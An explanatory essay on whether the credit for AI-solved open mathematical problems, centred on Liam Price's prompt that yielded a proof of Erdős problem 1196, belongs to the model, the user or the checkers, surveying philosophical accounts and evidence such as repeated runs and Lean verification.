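# When language models solve problems their users could not: the evidence, and where the capability resides

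## What is being asked, and the background it needs

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, typed one prompt into a language model and got a correct proof of a 60-year-old conjecture. He could not check the proof himself. The question is whose ability produced it.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by writing the continuation. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody believes but nobody has yet proved. Some prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the one Price typed in, number 1196 on a public list of problems, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price studied some mathematics in college before leaving, but he told Quanta Magazine for *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling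 to AI* that he doesn't understand enough to verify the solutions he gets.

He is not the only one. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list, was surprised that most of the new results on it came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. This was the pattern until May 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a much bigger result of its own.

### The user, the model, the harness and the checker

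"AI solved it" and "he solved it with AI" both run together several parties that are worth keeping apart.

The *user* is the person who gives the problem to the model and receives its answer. The *model* is the trained language model without added software. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. The computer draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete, with no step that can look up a paper or run a calculation.

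A *harness* is the software around a model that runs it repeatedly, gives it tools, or has it review its own drafts. For example, if the model's output contains a request for a literature search in an agreed format, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The industry calls the model and harness together an agent.

The *checker* is whoever or whatever establishes that an answer is correct. It can be an expert, a program, an experiment, or the user.

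These borders are hard to draw in practice. A ChatGPT subscription comes with a harness, which as Liu points out includes web search and the ability to run code. So a report that "the model" did something from a single prompt may well describe a model plus a fair amount of software the user never sees. The border between user and harness also moves. On other problems, Price would paste a solution into a fresh chat, ask for a check, and repeat until he had something that looked workable. Companies now have software that automates this kind of iteration, which makes the same work look like the machine's skill rather than the user's.

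*Unaided* means without AI, but with the ordinary resources the person has, such as books and web search. The term doesn't specify how much time the person has, which matters a lot because someone who can't solve a problem in an afternoon may solve it in three years with a good textbook. *Uplift* is the difference in performance between people who have an AI system and comparable people who don't. For example, if 60% of people with the system complete a task and 20% of comparable people without it do, the uplift is 40 percentage points.

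The 40-point uplift depends on the users' skill as well as the model's. If specialists who already succeed 95% of the time used the same model, the uplift could not exceed five points. The uplift also doesn't show how well the model would have done without users. It might have scored 30%, or it might have scored 90%, which would mean the users made its results worse.

### Four acts that usually go together

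A mathematician who solves a problem by hand chooses the problem, finds a solution, recognises that it is correct, and understands it. Usually one person does all of this over the same few months, so there is little reason to ask which part was the achievement.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He says that AI tools made it extremely fast to generate and verify a proof for problem 1196, but digesting it still took slow, expert human attention. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) adds two later stages, acceptance by other mathematicians and inclusion in textbooks.

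His sequence, though, starts with an open problem that someone had to pose. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes this point with Alan Turing's 1936 paper, one of the foundations of computer science. Before Turing had anything to prove, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object, and no amount of skill at proving would have given him that idea.

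In Price's case, different parties performed the four acts. Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed the question in 1966, Bloom put it on his list, and Price picked it without knowing its history, so the success is very weak evidence that either Price or the model can choose a good problem. The model found the solution. Price had only the impression that it was "what looked like a right solution". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate friend, saw that it might be special, and experts then took over. Understanding came last, when Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a general method and settled further conjectures with it in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the paper behind Tao's post. Price and Tao are among its eight authors.

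Recognising and understanding are the two that people most often confuse. To recognise that a proof is correct is to have good grounds for believing it, which can be second-hand. To understand it, in Liu's description, is to know why it works, which idea is essential and how it connects to other results. Tao warns that an important theorem may soon have a proof that has passed every check but that nobody can explain. Understanding without discovery is much more familiar, since any student who follows a textbook proof understands something they did not find and probably could not have found. A user therefore may or may not gain real knowledge from a machine's solution.

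### Why checking can be easier than solving

The simplest way to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 is to try dividing it by the primes in order: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 22 primes fail, but the 23rd, 83, works and gives 97 as the other factor. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97, which even a child who would have given up the search early can do. With longer numbers, finding the factors becomes enormously harder than checking them.

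There is also a shortcut for factoring 8,051. It equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of squares a² − b² always factors into (a − b)(a + b), which immediately gives 83 × 97. So the difficulty of finding an answer depends heavily on where the solver starts, though the difficulty of checking it barely changes. Repeated failures with one method are therefore little evidence about other methods.

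Some research problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody had produced one with 668 rows, though a computer could easily test a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The research organisation Epoch AI listed the problem in *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems, which includes only those where a program can check any proposed solution. Liu notes that in August 2026, three people working with Anthropic's model Claude announced a 668-row Hadamard matrix.

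Most problems have solutions that are harder to check. Price's conjecture concerns every member of an infinite family of sets, so a proof of it is an argument that somebody has to follow rather than a single object that can be tested. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls this work "extremely labor intensive". Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but it can become harder when a model writes pages faster than anyone can read them. Bloom complains of papers of 100 to 200 pages for which an AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human has read or will read.

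### Proofs, open problems and Lean

A *proof* is a chain of reasoning that leads from statements mathematicians already accept to a new one, with no step that the reader has to take on faith. For example, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is a multiple of two. This covers every pair of odd numbers, whereas testing a billion pairs would leave others unchecked.

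An *open problem* is a question that nobody knows of an answer to. The label reflects what people are aware of, so a problem can be listed as open after it has been solved. Problem 333 on Bloom's list was listed as open until Christmas Day 2025, when Barreto posted an AI-generated proof and another user replied within hours that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who travelled constantly and posed questions wherever he went, often with a cash prize of $10 to several thousand dollars. An *Erdős problem* is a question he posed or popularised that is listed at erdosproblems.com, a catalogue Bloom has kept since 2023. On 17 October 2026, the catalogue held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to the website *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

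Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have become central to fields of mathematics. Many others, Epoch AI warns, never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once anyone, human or AI, made a modest effort. The significance of an AI solving an Erdős problem therefore depends on which problem it solved.

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Users have to trust the kernel, but de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that other programs can check an exported proof independently. Much of Lean's appeal comes from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that the kernel has already checked. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as his main reason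 for using Lean.

Lean changes a lot for somebody in Price's position, because it can establish that a proof is valid without anyone who can follow it. But it can't establish that the code states the right problem. The sample code on the Lean website defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. If "greater than 1" were deleted, the number 1 would count as prime, and Lean would still accept valid proofs about these wrong primes. The match between the Lean statement and the original problem is called *statement fidelity*, and it is one reason why Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises some tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. Lean also can't establish that a result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, remarks that it will certify that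 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### "He could not" and "nobody could"

News reports of cases like Price's tend to confuse two claims. One is that the user could not have solved the problem. This claim is about one person, or people like him, so the evidence for it has to show how well such people do on similar problems, unaided and in a stated time.

The other is that no human could have solved it. Sixty years without a solution show only that the people who tried did not succeed by the routes they tried. Tao thinks the people who worked on problem 1196 "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem was maybe easier than expected. If he's right, some human could quite possibly have solved it, even though Price could not, much as someone dividing 8,051 by primes might suddenly notice that it is the difference of two squares.

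Even the claim that the user could not have solved the problem needs some care. Price never tried to prove the conjecture by hand, so we know only that he did not prove it. Inferring that he could not seems safe for a research problem that specialists had failed to solve. It is much less safe for everyday work, where users might have finished the job themselves in a few days.

### Three candidate answers

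The possible answers to the opening question come down to three.

- The capability is in the model, which supplied the decisive idea and would have supplied it to anyone who typed the same words.
- The capability is in the user, whose skill in picking problems, wording prompts and judging replies the model reflects back.
- The capability is in the whole arrangement, because a solution that others can rely on takes a model, its harness and a user, and also the people and programs that check.

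Price's case gives some support to all three. He did not supply the mathematical idea, but he and Barreto had spent months learning how to prompt these models. They had found that GPT-5.2, an earlier model, made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Without the experts, he would have had several pages that he could not understand.

The answer matters because it changes what we should expect when the next person uses the model. If the capability is in the model, anyone with the same subscription has it too, and can use it for good or harm. If it comes from the user, giving out subscriptions will mostly help people who were already skilled. If it depends on the model, the user and the people who check the results, then adding users without adding checkers will produce many possible solutions but few usable ones.

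## Ways to tell whether a capability belongs to the model, the user or the checker

We can't tell from a single success like Price's whether the capability belongs to the model, the user or the people who checked the proof, because all of them played a part. To find out, we need to know what would have happened if one of them had been missing or replaced. Philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists have proposed several accounts of where such abilities lie. Most of these accounts came before models began solving open problems, so we can compare them with what happened later.

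### Succeeding once and being able to

One correct output doesn't establish a capability. A program that picks every word at random has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof of Price's conjecture, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. A badly worded prompt can also make a model fail at something it does easily when the user asks differently, so a single failure doesn't rule out a capability.

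Philosophers have held since at least G. E. Moore in the 1910s that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. Others have adapted this *conditional analysis* to language models. Because it's unclear whether a model ever tries to do anything, they ask instead whether its output is best explained as directed at the task. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, outputs best explained that way reliably succeed. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the harness.

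We can test whether an output is directed at a task by checking that it changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If we change 23 to 24, the answer should become 58, and if we write "plus" instead of "+", it should stay at 57. Now suppose the user had begun with "Whatever I ask, output 57." The answer to the first question is still correct, but it won't change when 23 becomes 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add. A similar test for proofs would be to alter a conjecture slightly so that it becomes false. If the model produces an equally confident proof of the false version, its success with the true one is weaker evidence that it can prove theorems.

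This analysis is attractive mainly because it separates what a model can do from what it happens to do. A better prompt can raise the success rate without giving the model any new ability. If the prompt contains the answer, success shows only that the model can repeat it. The analysis works less well for a model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt the task. It may still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but for practical purposes it can't do the task.

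It also leaves open how much reliability is enough. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a regularity over many similar tasks, so a single failure is not enough to diagnose a missing capability. By the same reasoning, a single success should not be enough to show that the model has the capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a given problem. The model solves some problems reliably and has practically zero probability of solving others. Between these extremes is a region of high variance, where a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

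Price's proof shows only that the model's chance of solving problem 1196 wasn't practically zero. To estimate that chance, someone would have to run the same model on the problem many times, with web search turned off so that it couldn't look up the proof, which is now public. A newer model wouldn't work because its training data may include the proof.

### When the questioner knows the answer

Clever Hans was a German horse that became famous in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. A scientific commission asked the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to find out how the horse did it. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of Pfungst's experiments compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't.

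Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of testing whether the horse Hans could add. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. He had been relying on small, unconscious changes in his questioners' posture and couldn't add.

Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a user who knows the right answer can steer a model to it without meaning to. Suppose such a user asks for a plan, and the first one has a mistake. He asks whether the model is sure about step three. The model guesses again, and he keeps objecting until the plan is right. By stopping there, he picks out the correct guess from the series. The transcript ends with a correct plan and looks like a success for the model, but in Kambhampati's view the credit "falls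 squarely on the human in the loop".

Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program sends the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again. These are good questions to ask about any reported success. The argument that the capability came from the user is most convincing when a specialist has spent weeks in conversation with a model, since each time the specialist expressed doubt, it may have steered the model away from a dead end.

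A correct answer that the user neither knew nor could recognise would count against the Clever Hans argument. Price's case comes very close to that. He used only one prompt, so he had no chance to steer the model by objecting, and he couldn't have steered it towards a proof that nobody knew. His case resembles the test in which the numbers were whispered to Hans separately, except that this time the answer was right. The Clever Hans argument therefore doesn't explain his result, though it may well explain others.

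Cues can also come from the question itself. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that single words and pairs of neighbouring words were enough to predict the correct answers on several multiple-choice tests for language models. A model could score above chance on such a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The study doesn't establish that models do this, but it shows that removing the knowledgeable user isn't always enough to rule out cues. Open problems are much safer because whoever wrote the question didn't have the answer.

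### The model as a mirror

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) puts even more weight on the user. He examined three interviews with language models that reached very different conclusions about whether the models were intelligent, and suggested that each model had mirrored its interviewer. He calls this a reverse Turing test because the machine's replies reveal how intelligent the person is, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a person judges whether a machine can pass for human. Sejnowski's own experience with ChatGPT fits this idea. "It seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back to me," he told the Salk Institute (2023).

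A user's expertise could plausibly shape the answer, because a language model continues text. A question in a specialist's vocabulary is most likely to be followed by a specialist's answer, while a vague question gets the sort of reply that usually follows vague questions. If that is most of what happens, good answers should go mainly to people who already know a lot.

If a user gets a correct proof that he can't follow, the proof doesn't reflect his own mathematics. A few well-documented cases of this kind are enough to refute the strong version of Sejnowski's idea that a model mirrors its user. A weaker version is consistent with them. The model may have the ability while the user's wording affects how much of it appears, and some prompts do raise success without adding any mathematics. Sejnowski offered the mirror only as a possibility, and he was writing about conversations with two early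 models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. Researchers could measure how far the idea applies to current models solving problems by giving different people the same model.

### Ability spread over a larger system

The capability may not belong to the model, the user or the checker alone. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by a quarter takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape would fit. If a brain implant did the same turning, we would happily call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

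In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers require that the person and the outside thing affect each other and jointly produce the behaviour. If someone takes the outside thing away, the system's competence drops, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". This describes some work with language models rather well. A mathematician who spends the day trying out a model's suggestions, rejecting most of them and feeding the rest back is a lot like a Tetris player who presses a button to rotate the shapes on the screen. Asking whether the mathematician or the model had the idea may be no more useful than asking whether the player or the button turned the shape.

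It describes Price's case less well, because a single prompt is hardly a two-way interaction. Clark and Chalmers also argue that Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in his notebook, believes the museum is there even before he looks it up. Agent Communications Vault's *The Extended Mind* lists their conditions for such outside beliefs: the record is constantly available, he can get at it directly, he accepts it automatically when he finds it, and he consciously accepted it in the past. Price had never accepted the proof before, and when it appeared he showed it to Barreto instead of accepting it automatically.

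If performance drops when the model is removed but not when the user is, that would count against the extended mind account. Without the model, Price has no proof. If a short script that pasted the problem into ChatGPT got a proof just as often as he did, the script could replace him, and calling the model an extension of his mind would add nothing to the explanation. A real partnership should do better than either partner alone, but in some trials the AI alone did better than people using it.

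In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary wider still, comparing language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number that anyone can act on. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters are in the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, describes language models as less like minds than like "a new form of information retrieval".

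This account explains why models know so much, but it's less clear what would refute it. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model that did as well on new problems as on familiar ones would count against their account. But they also expect that models may reveal "unprecedented connections" between distant fields, so a solution to an open problem wouldn't clearly contradict it.

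The account also does little to explain who did what in a particular case. A mathematician who proves a theorem relies on thousands of earlier mathematicians, through textbooks, lectures and papers. We still usually credit the proof to her rather than to the mathematical community, because her colleagues had the same textbooks and didn't prove the theorem.

### Changing one part at a time

These views imply different results when someone swaps or removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives three substitution tests.

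| Substitution | If success stays about the same | If success falls sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, change the user | The first user's skill was not necessary | The first user contributed something, such as mathematical knowledge, better prompts or more patience |
| Keep the user, change to a weaker model | The user carried the task, or it was easy enough for both models | The user's skill is not sufficient without the stronger model |
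| Remove the checker | The model's answers are mostly right as they come | The checker was guiding the search or picking correct answers out from wrong ones |

The first test requires many attempts from each user, because differences between users can arise by chance. Suppose ten people each try a problem once, with a model that solves it 10% of the time regardless of who prompts it. The chance that exactly one of them succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That person would seem better at prompting than the other nine, even though all ten had the same chance of success.

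If real differences between users remain, the next step is to give everyone the successful user's prompt. An advantage that comes from good wording will then disappear, but skill at recognising a promising answer is harder to copy. The most extreme version of this test is to remove the user and give the problem directly to the model.

*Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026) comes close to the second test.

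In this workshop, students wrote prompts that asked a model to plan a route. With an ordinary model, 48.8% of the prompts spelled out a path the student had already worked out, and 23.4% gave strategic hints, such as that the path consists of two spirals. The instructor then explained that a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, could do well with only a concise description of the task, and the students' prompts changed accordingly. The same students who had planned the route for the first model left the planning to the second. This test should also keep the harness fixed, because changing it can have a large effect of its own.

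The third test is the most complicated because a checker can do two jobs. It can reject wrong answers during the search, and it can give people grounds for relying on the final answer. Experiments on the first job go back to *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which used Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 210 of 600 puzzles (35%) by itself. When a program checked each plan and sent back the errors it found, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds.

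The checker never proposed a plan, so the extra 47 points also depended on the model. In a version of the puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects, GPT-4 solved almost nothing by itself and only about 10% with the checker. Repeated attempts didn't make up for everything the model lacked, either. If every puzzle had a 35% chance of success on each of 15 independent tries, the model would have solved 99.8% of them (1 − 0.65¹⁵). It solved 82%, which suggests that some puzzles were beyond it, however often the checker sent it back.

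Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers in experiments on colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. It failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. This matters for users like Price, who have relied on fresh chats to check their answers, but the result is old enough that the experiments need repeating with each new generation of models.

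Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 tries. In 300 independent tries, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which a perfect checker would identify. Without the checker, the user has 300 answers, of which about three are correct, and doesn't know which. The model is the same in both cases, so whether it makes sense to say that it "can solve" the problem depends on whether checking the answers is practical.

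### How much a choice can add

Some people suspect that the capability belongs to the user, who has the judgement to pick the one correct answer from the many the model produces. Simple arithmetic shows how much this selection can explain.

A user who picks one of k outputs adds at most log₂(k) bits of information, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For 1,000 outputs that is about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A page of English has around 3,000 characters, and a common rough estimate is one bit per character, so a one-page proof contains about 3,000 bits, of which the user's choice supplies at most about 10.

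Picking from k outputs can multiply the chance of success by at most k. If the program that prints random words has about a 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰ chance of printing one particular page-long proof, a user who inspects 1,000 pages improves this to about 1 in 2²⁹⁹⁰. Even if the same proof could be worded in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, the chance would be about 1 in 2¹⁹⁹⁰, so the user has practically no chance of finding a proof in random text. Conversely, if a user has at least an even chance of finding a correct proof among 1,000 outputs, the model must be producing correct proofs at least once in 2,000 tries on average, which is already remarkable for an open problem.

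The number k has to count everyone's attempts, including unreported failures. If 10,000 people made 100 attempts each, k is a million, which is only about 20 bits of selection. That is too little to explain where a proof came from. But selection can badly distort estimates of how often the model succeeds, because one published success looks the same whether the model solves such problems half the time or once in a million tries.

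The calculation covers only choosing. Whatever the user types counts separately, and a paragraph of hints may contain the main idea of the proof.

A more serious limit is that bits measure how much somebody specified, not how hard it was to find. A short computer program can print the first million decimal digits of π, which would take over three million bits to write out, and no one would call the printout a discovery. But a single bit can also help a great deal. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, regards "one-bit" cheating as the major problem to come, according to ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*. An accomplice may only need to signal that there is a winning move, so that a strong player knows when to stop and look for it. Regan adds that a live audience might give this signal unintentionally, as people did with Clever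 Hans.

Mathematics has hints like this. "The conjecture is false" is one bit of information, and it could save a mathematician years of looking for a proof. Tao thinks earlier researchers on problem 1196 took a slight wrong turn at the first move. If he is right, a hint against that move might have been all they needed.

The fair way to value a hint, however short, is to run the model with and without it and compare the success rates. A solver can replace a one-bit hint by trying both possibilities, at twice the work, if it knows which question the hint answers and can tell when an attempt has worked. Often neither is the case. The researchers on problem 1196 presumably didn't see their first move as a choice, and a chess player can't play the same position twice. A good hint-giver contributes mostly by knowing which of many possible questions to answer.

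### Whether the solution was already in the training data

Another objection is that the training data already contained the solution and the model merely reproduced it when prompted, so neither the user nor the model deserves credit for solving the problem.

Kambhampati describes language models as doing "approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild text word by word from patterns in their training data, mixing pieces as they go. His main evidence comes from renaming the blocks and actions in puzzles, which shouldn't affect a model that is really planning and doesn't affect ordinary planning software. When the researchers used misleading names, GPT-4 fell from 210 correct plans out of 600 to 1, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 356 to none.

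These results are strong evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they were only retrieving. Misleading names could also confuse someone who was reasoning, and people find some logic puzzles much harder when the wording is unfamiliar. The term "approximate retrieval" is also too broad, since it includes both copying a solution and combining pieces into something nobody had written before. A model can produce a correct solution in at least three different ways.

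The model may *retrieve* the solution, because all or most of it was in the training data or in text the model could look up. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes an extreme case that the philosopher Ned Block imagined, a machine with a gigantic table of all the likely courses of the first few minutes of a conversation. The machine could seem intelligent while only looking things up. But its table holds only what somebody put into it, so it can't contain a proof that no one has found. Pure retrieval therefore can't solve a problem that is really open, but it could solve one that people only believe to be open, and the way to test for it is to search the literature.

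A model may instead *recombine* known methods in a way that nobody had tried on this problem. The difference-of-squares shortcut for factoring 8,051 is a small example, since many people know the algebra and arithmetic it needs but have never combined them. Much of published mathematics is of this kind. Such a result isn't trivial just because its ingredients were in the training data. If there are 1,000 known techniques and a proof uses five of them in order, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and each technique still has to fit the one before it. Picking the right sequence takes about 50 bits of information, far more than the ten that a user supplies by choosing among 1,000 outputs. Most of the difficulty is in finding that sequence, and a model that finds it has done something that the people who wrote its training data had not.

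Finally, a model may *introduce* a new method or concept, as Turing did when he defined a mathematical object based on a clerk following a rulebook. This is the hardest of the three to establish. Experts can report that they know of no precedent, but none of them has read everything, and a language model is trained on more text than any of them has read. An idea's later usefulness suggests that it is new but doesn't prove it. The idea in the proof of problem 1196 led to further results, but a familiar idea from one field can be just as fruitful when applied in another.

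A retrieved solution may be as good for the user as a new one. But it weakens the claim that the user couldn't have solved the problem unaided, because unaided people are allowed to use libraries and search engines. How much it weakens the claim depends on how hard the solution was to find. Erdős's own solution to problem number 333, for example, had not been listed in the catalogue of his problems.

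## Case reports of hard problems solved from short prompts

Liam Price gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026, without knowing that anyone had worked on it. He told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". A reader later copied his prompt into the Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m.

Price told the model not to search the internet. He described the task as a test of how well it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", named the area (number theory and primitive sets) and asked for a full proof or disproof. He then stated the problem and reminded the model that the argument might need novel elements. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. It took about another 30 minutes to write up the result as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly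 solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

The prompt contains no mathematics apart from the problem. It doesn't suggest a method, and the request for a "proof or disproof" leaves open whether the conjecture is true. Price added encouragement and framed the problem as a test, which was slightly misleading because whoever sets a test usually knows the answer.

### What the model proved

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 10} isn't, because 2 divides 10. Primitive sets can be infinite, and the primes are the best-known example.

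Erdős measured the size of a primitive set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a, where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 5, 9, 21} this gives 0.721 + 0.124 + 0.051 + 0.016 = 0.912. The primes give about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician now at Stanford University, proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set gives more.

Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets whose members are all at least x. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that as x grows, the largest possible total falls to 1. It can't fall any lower, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose total approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had proved the best previous upper limit, about 1.399. The model proved that the total is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks like 1/log x.

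The proof uses a random chain of divisors. In the version that Alexeev and colleagues published, the chain starts at a number n and repeatedly divides by a prime power (a prime or a power of one, such as 2, 3, 4, 8 or 9) until it reaches 1. The probability of dividing by a given power of the prime p is log p/log n.

Take n = 12. The prime powers that divide it are 2, 4 and 3, so the chain has three possible first steps:

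- to 6, with probability log 2/log 12, or about 0.28
- to 3, with probability log 2/log 12, or about 0.28
- to 4, with probability log 3/log 12, or about 0.44

These probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12, which is the factorisation 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 written with logarithms. The same argument works for every n.

Each number in the chain divides all the numbers before it. A primitive set can't contain two numbers where one divides the other, so it contains at most one number from the chain. Take the primitive set {3, 4} and a chain starting from 12. The chain reaches 4 with probability 0.44 and 3 with probability 0.39 (0.28 directly and 0.11 by way of 6). Since no chain reaches both, the probability that it reaches one of them is the sum, 0.83. The other 0.17 is the probability of the route 12, 6, 2, 1, which misses both. For any primitive set, this sum is a probability,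 so it can't exceed 1.

Alexeev and colleagues derive the conjecture by running the chain in reverse, so that it climbs from 1 through larger and larger multiples. The reversed chain lands on each large number a with probability very close to 1/(a log a). For a primitive set of large numbers, Erdős's sum is therefore almost equal to the probability that the chain meets the set, so the sum is at most about 1.

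Earlier researchers had in effect used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues explain that this rule tends to pick out numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than usual, and that the simplest argument based on it gives a limit of only about 1.78. The new chain usually favours the largest prime factor but can divide by others, which removes the bias.

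Lichtman criticized the proof's writing but praised its argument. He told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. But he also called the proof a "Book Proof", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). This was Erdős's highest praise, for a proof so elegant that God would have written it in his own book. A user who couldn't separate the argument from the writing might easily have thrown the proof away.

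### From one output to a paper by eight people

Price kept the proof because he could show it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge. Price's education is less clear. Quanta Magazine reports that he left college, while Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes him as having no formal training in mathematics and not yet having attended university. The accounts may agree, since Castelvecchi places him in England, where "college" often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds. Either way, he couldn't have written or checked the proof himself.

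Barreto alerted experts and, according to Castelvecchi, used software from the start-up Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean. He had said he would soon join OpenAI, so he wasn't a disinterested judge, but neither the Lean check nor the experts' reading depended on his opinion.

The paper that followed in May proves several results besides problem 1196, and its authors disclose how much the models contributed to each:

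- An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of problem 1196, and a similar run produced the first proof of problem 1217, a related question about chains of divisors.
- For a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, people contributed the chain and suggested two of the key lemmas (smaller results that a proof relies on), and GPT-5.4 Pro assisted.
- An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted with a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, which specialists had seen as a unifying theorem for the area.

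The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs. They also used ChatGPT to search the literature, proofread and suggest further remarks. They kept five of those remarks and discarded several. They credit a few steps to particular authors, such as Alexeev's Lean version of some of the results, and the whole initial proof of problem 1196 to the model. So Price's contribution was to choose the problem, type the prompt and show the result to the right person.

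### Ten more runs of problem 1196

heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Tao said this single successful run might have been luck. People run these models thousands of times on Erdős problems and mostly post the successes, so the model may only have been trying ideas until one worked. He proposed running the same model on problem 1196 again without internet access, and asked anyone who did so to announce the attempt beforehand and report the result either way.

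Arb Research, a research consultancy, shared ten such runs, which contributors discuss on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*. Eight ended with a claimed proof, after 38 to 67 minutes each. The other two ended with only an assessment that the conjecture was plausible, and one of them stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a fault. The count of eight comes from a quick reading of the outputs, not a full check of every proof. Even if all eight proofs are correct, with only ten runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

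Still, this makes luck a poor explanation. Almost all of the runs used a random chain, and two built theirs from a collection of random clocks, but none highlighted the particular chain in Price's proof. The model seems to have had several routes to a solution. Tao concluded that previous researchers had settled on a "somewhat suboptimal approach", while the runs kept to tools from discrete mathematics that work well on this problem.

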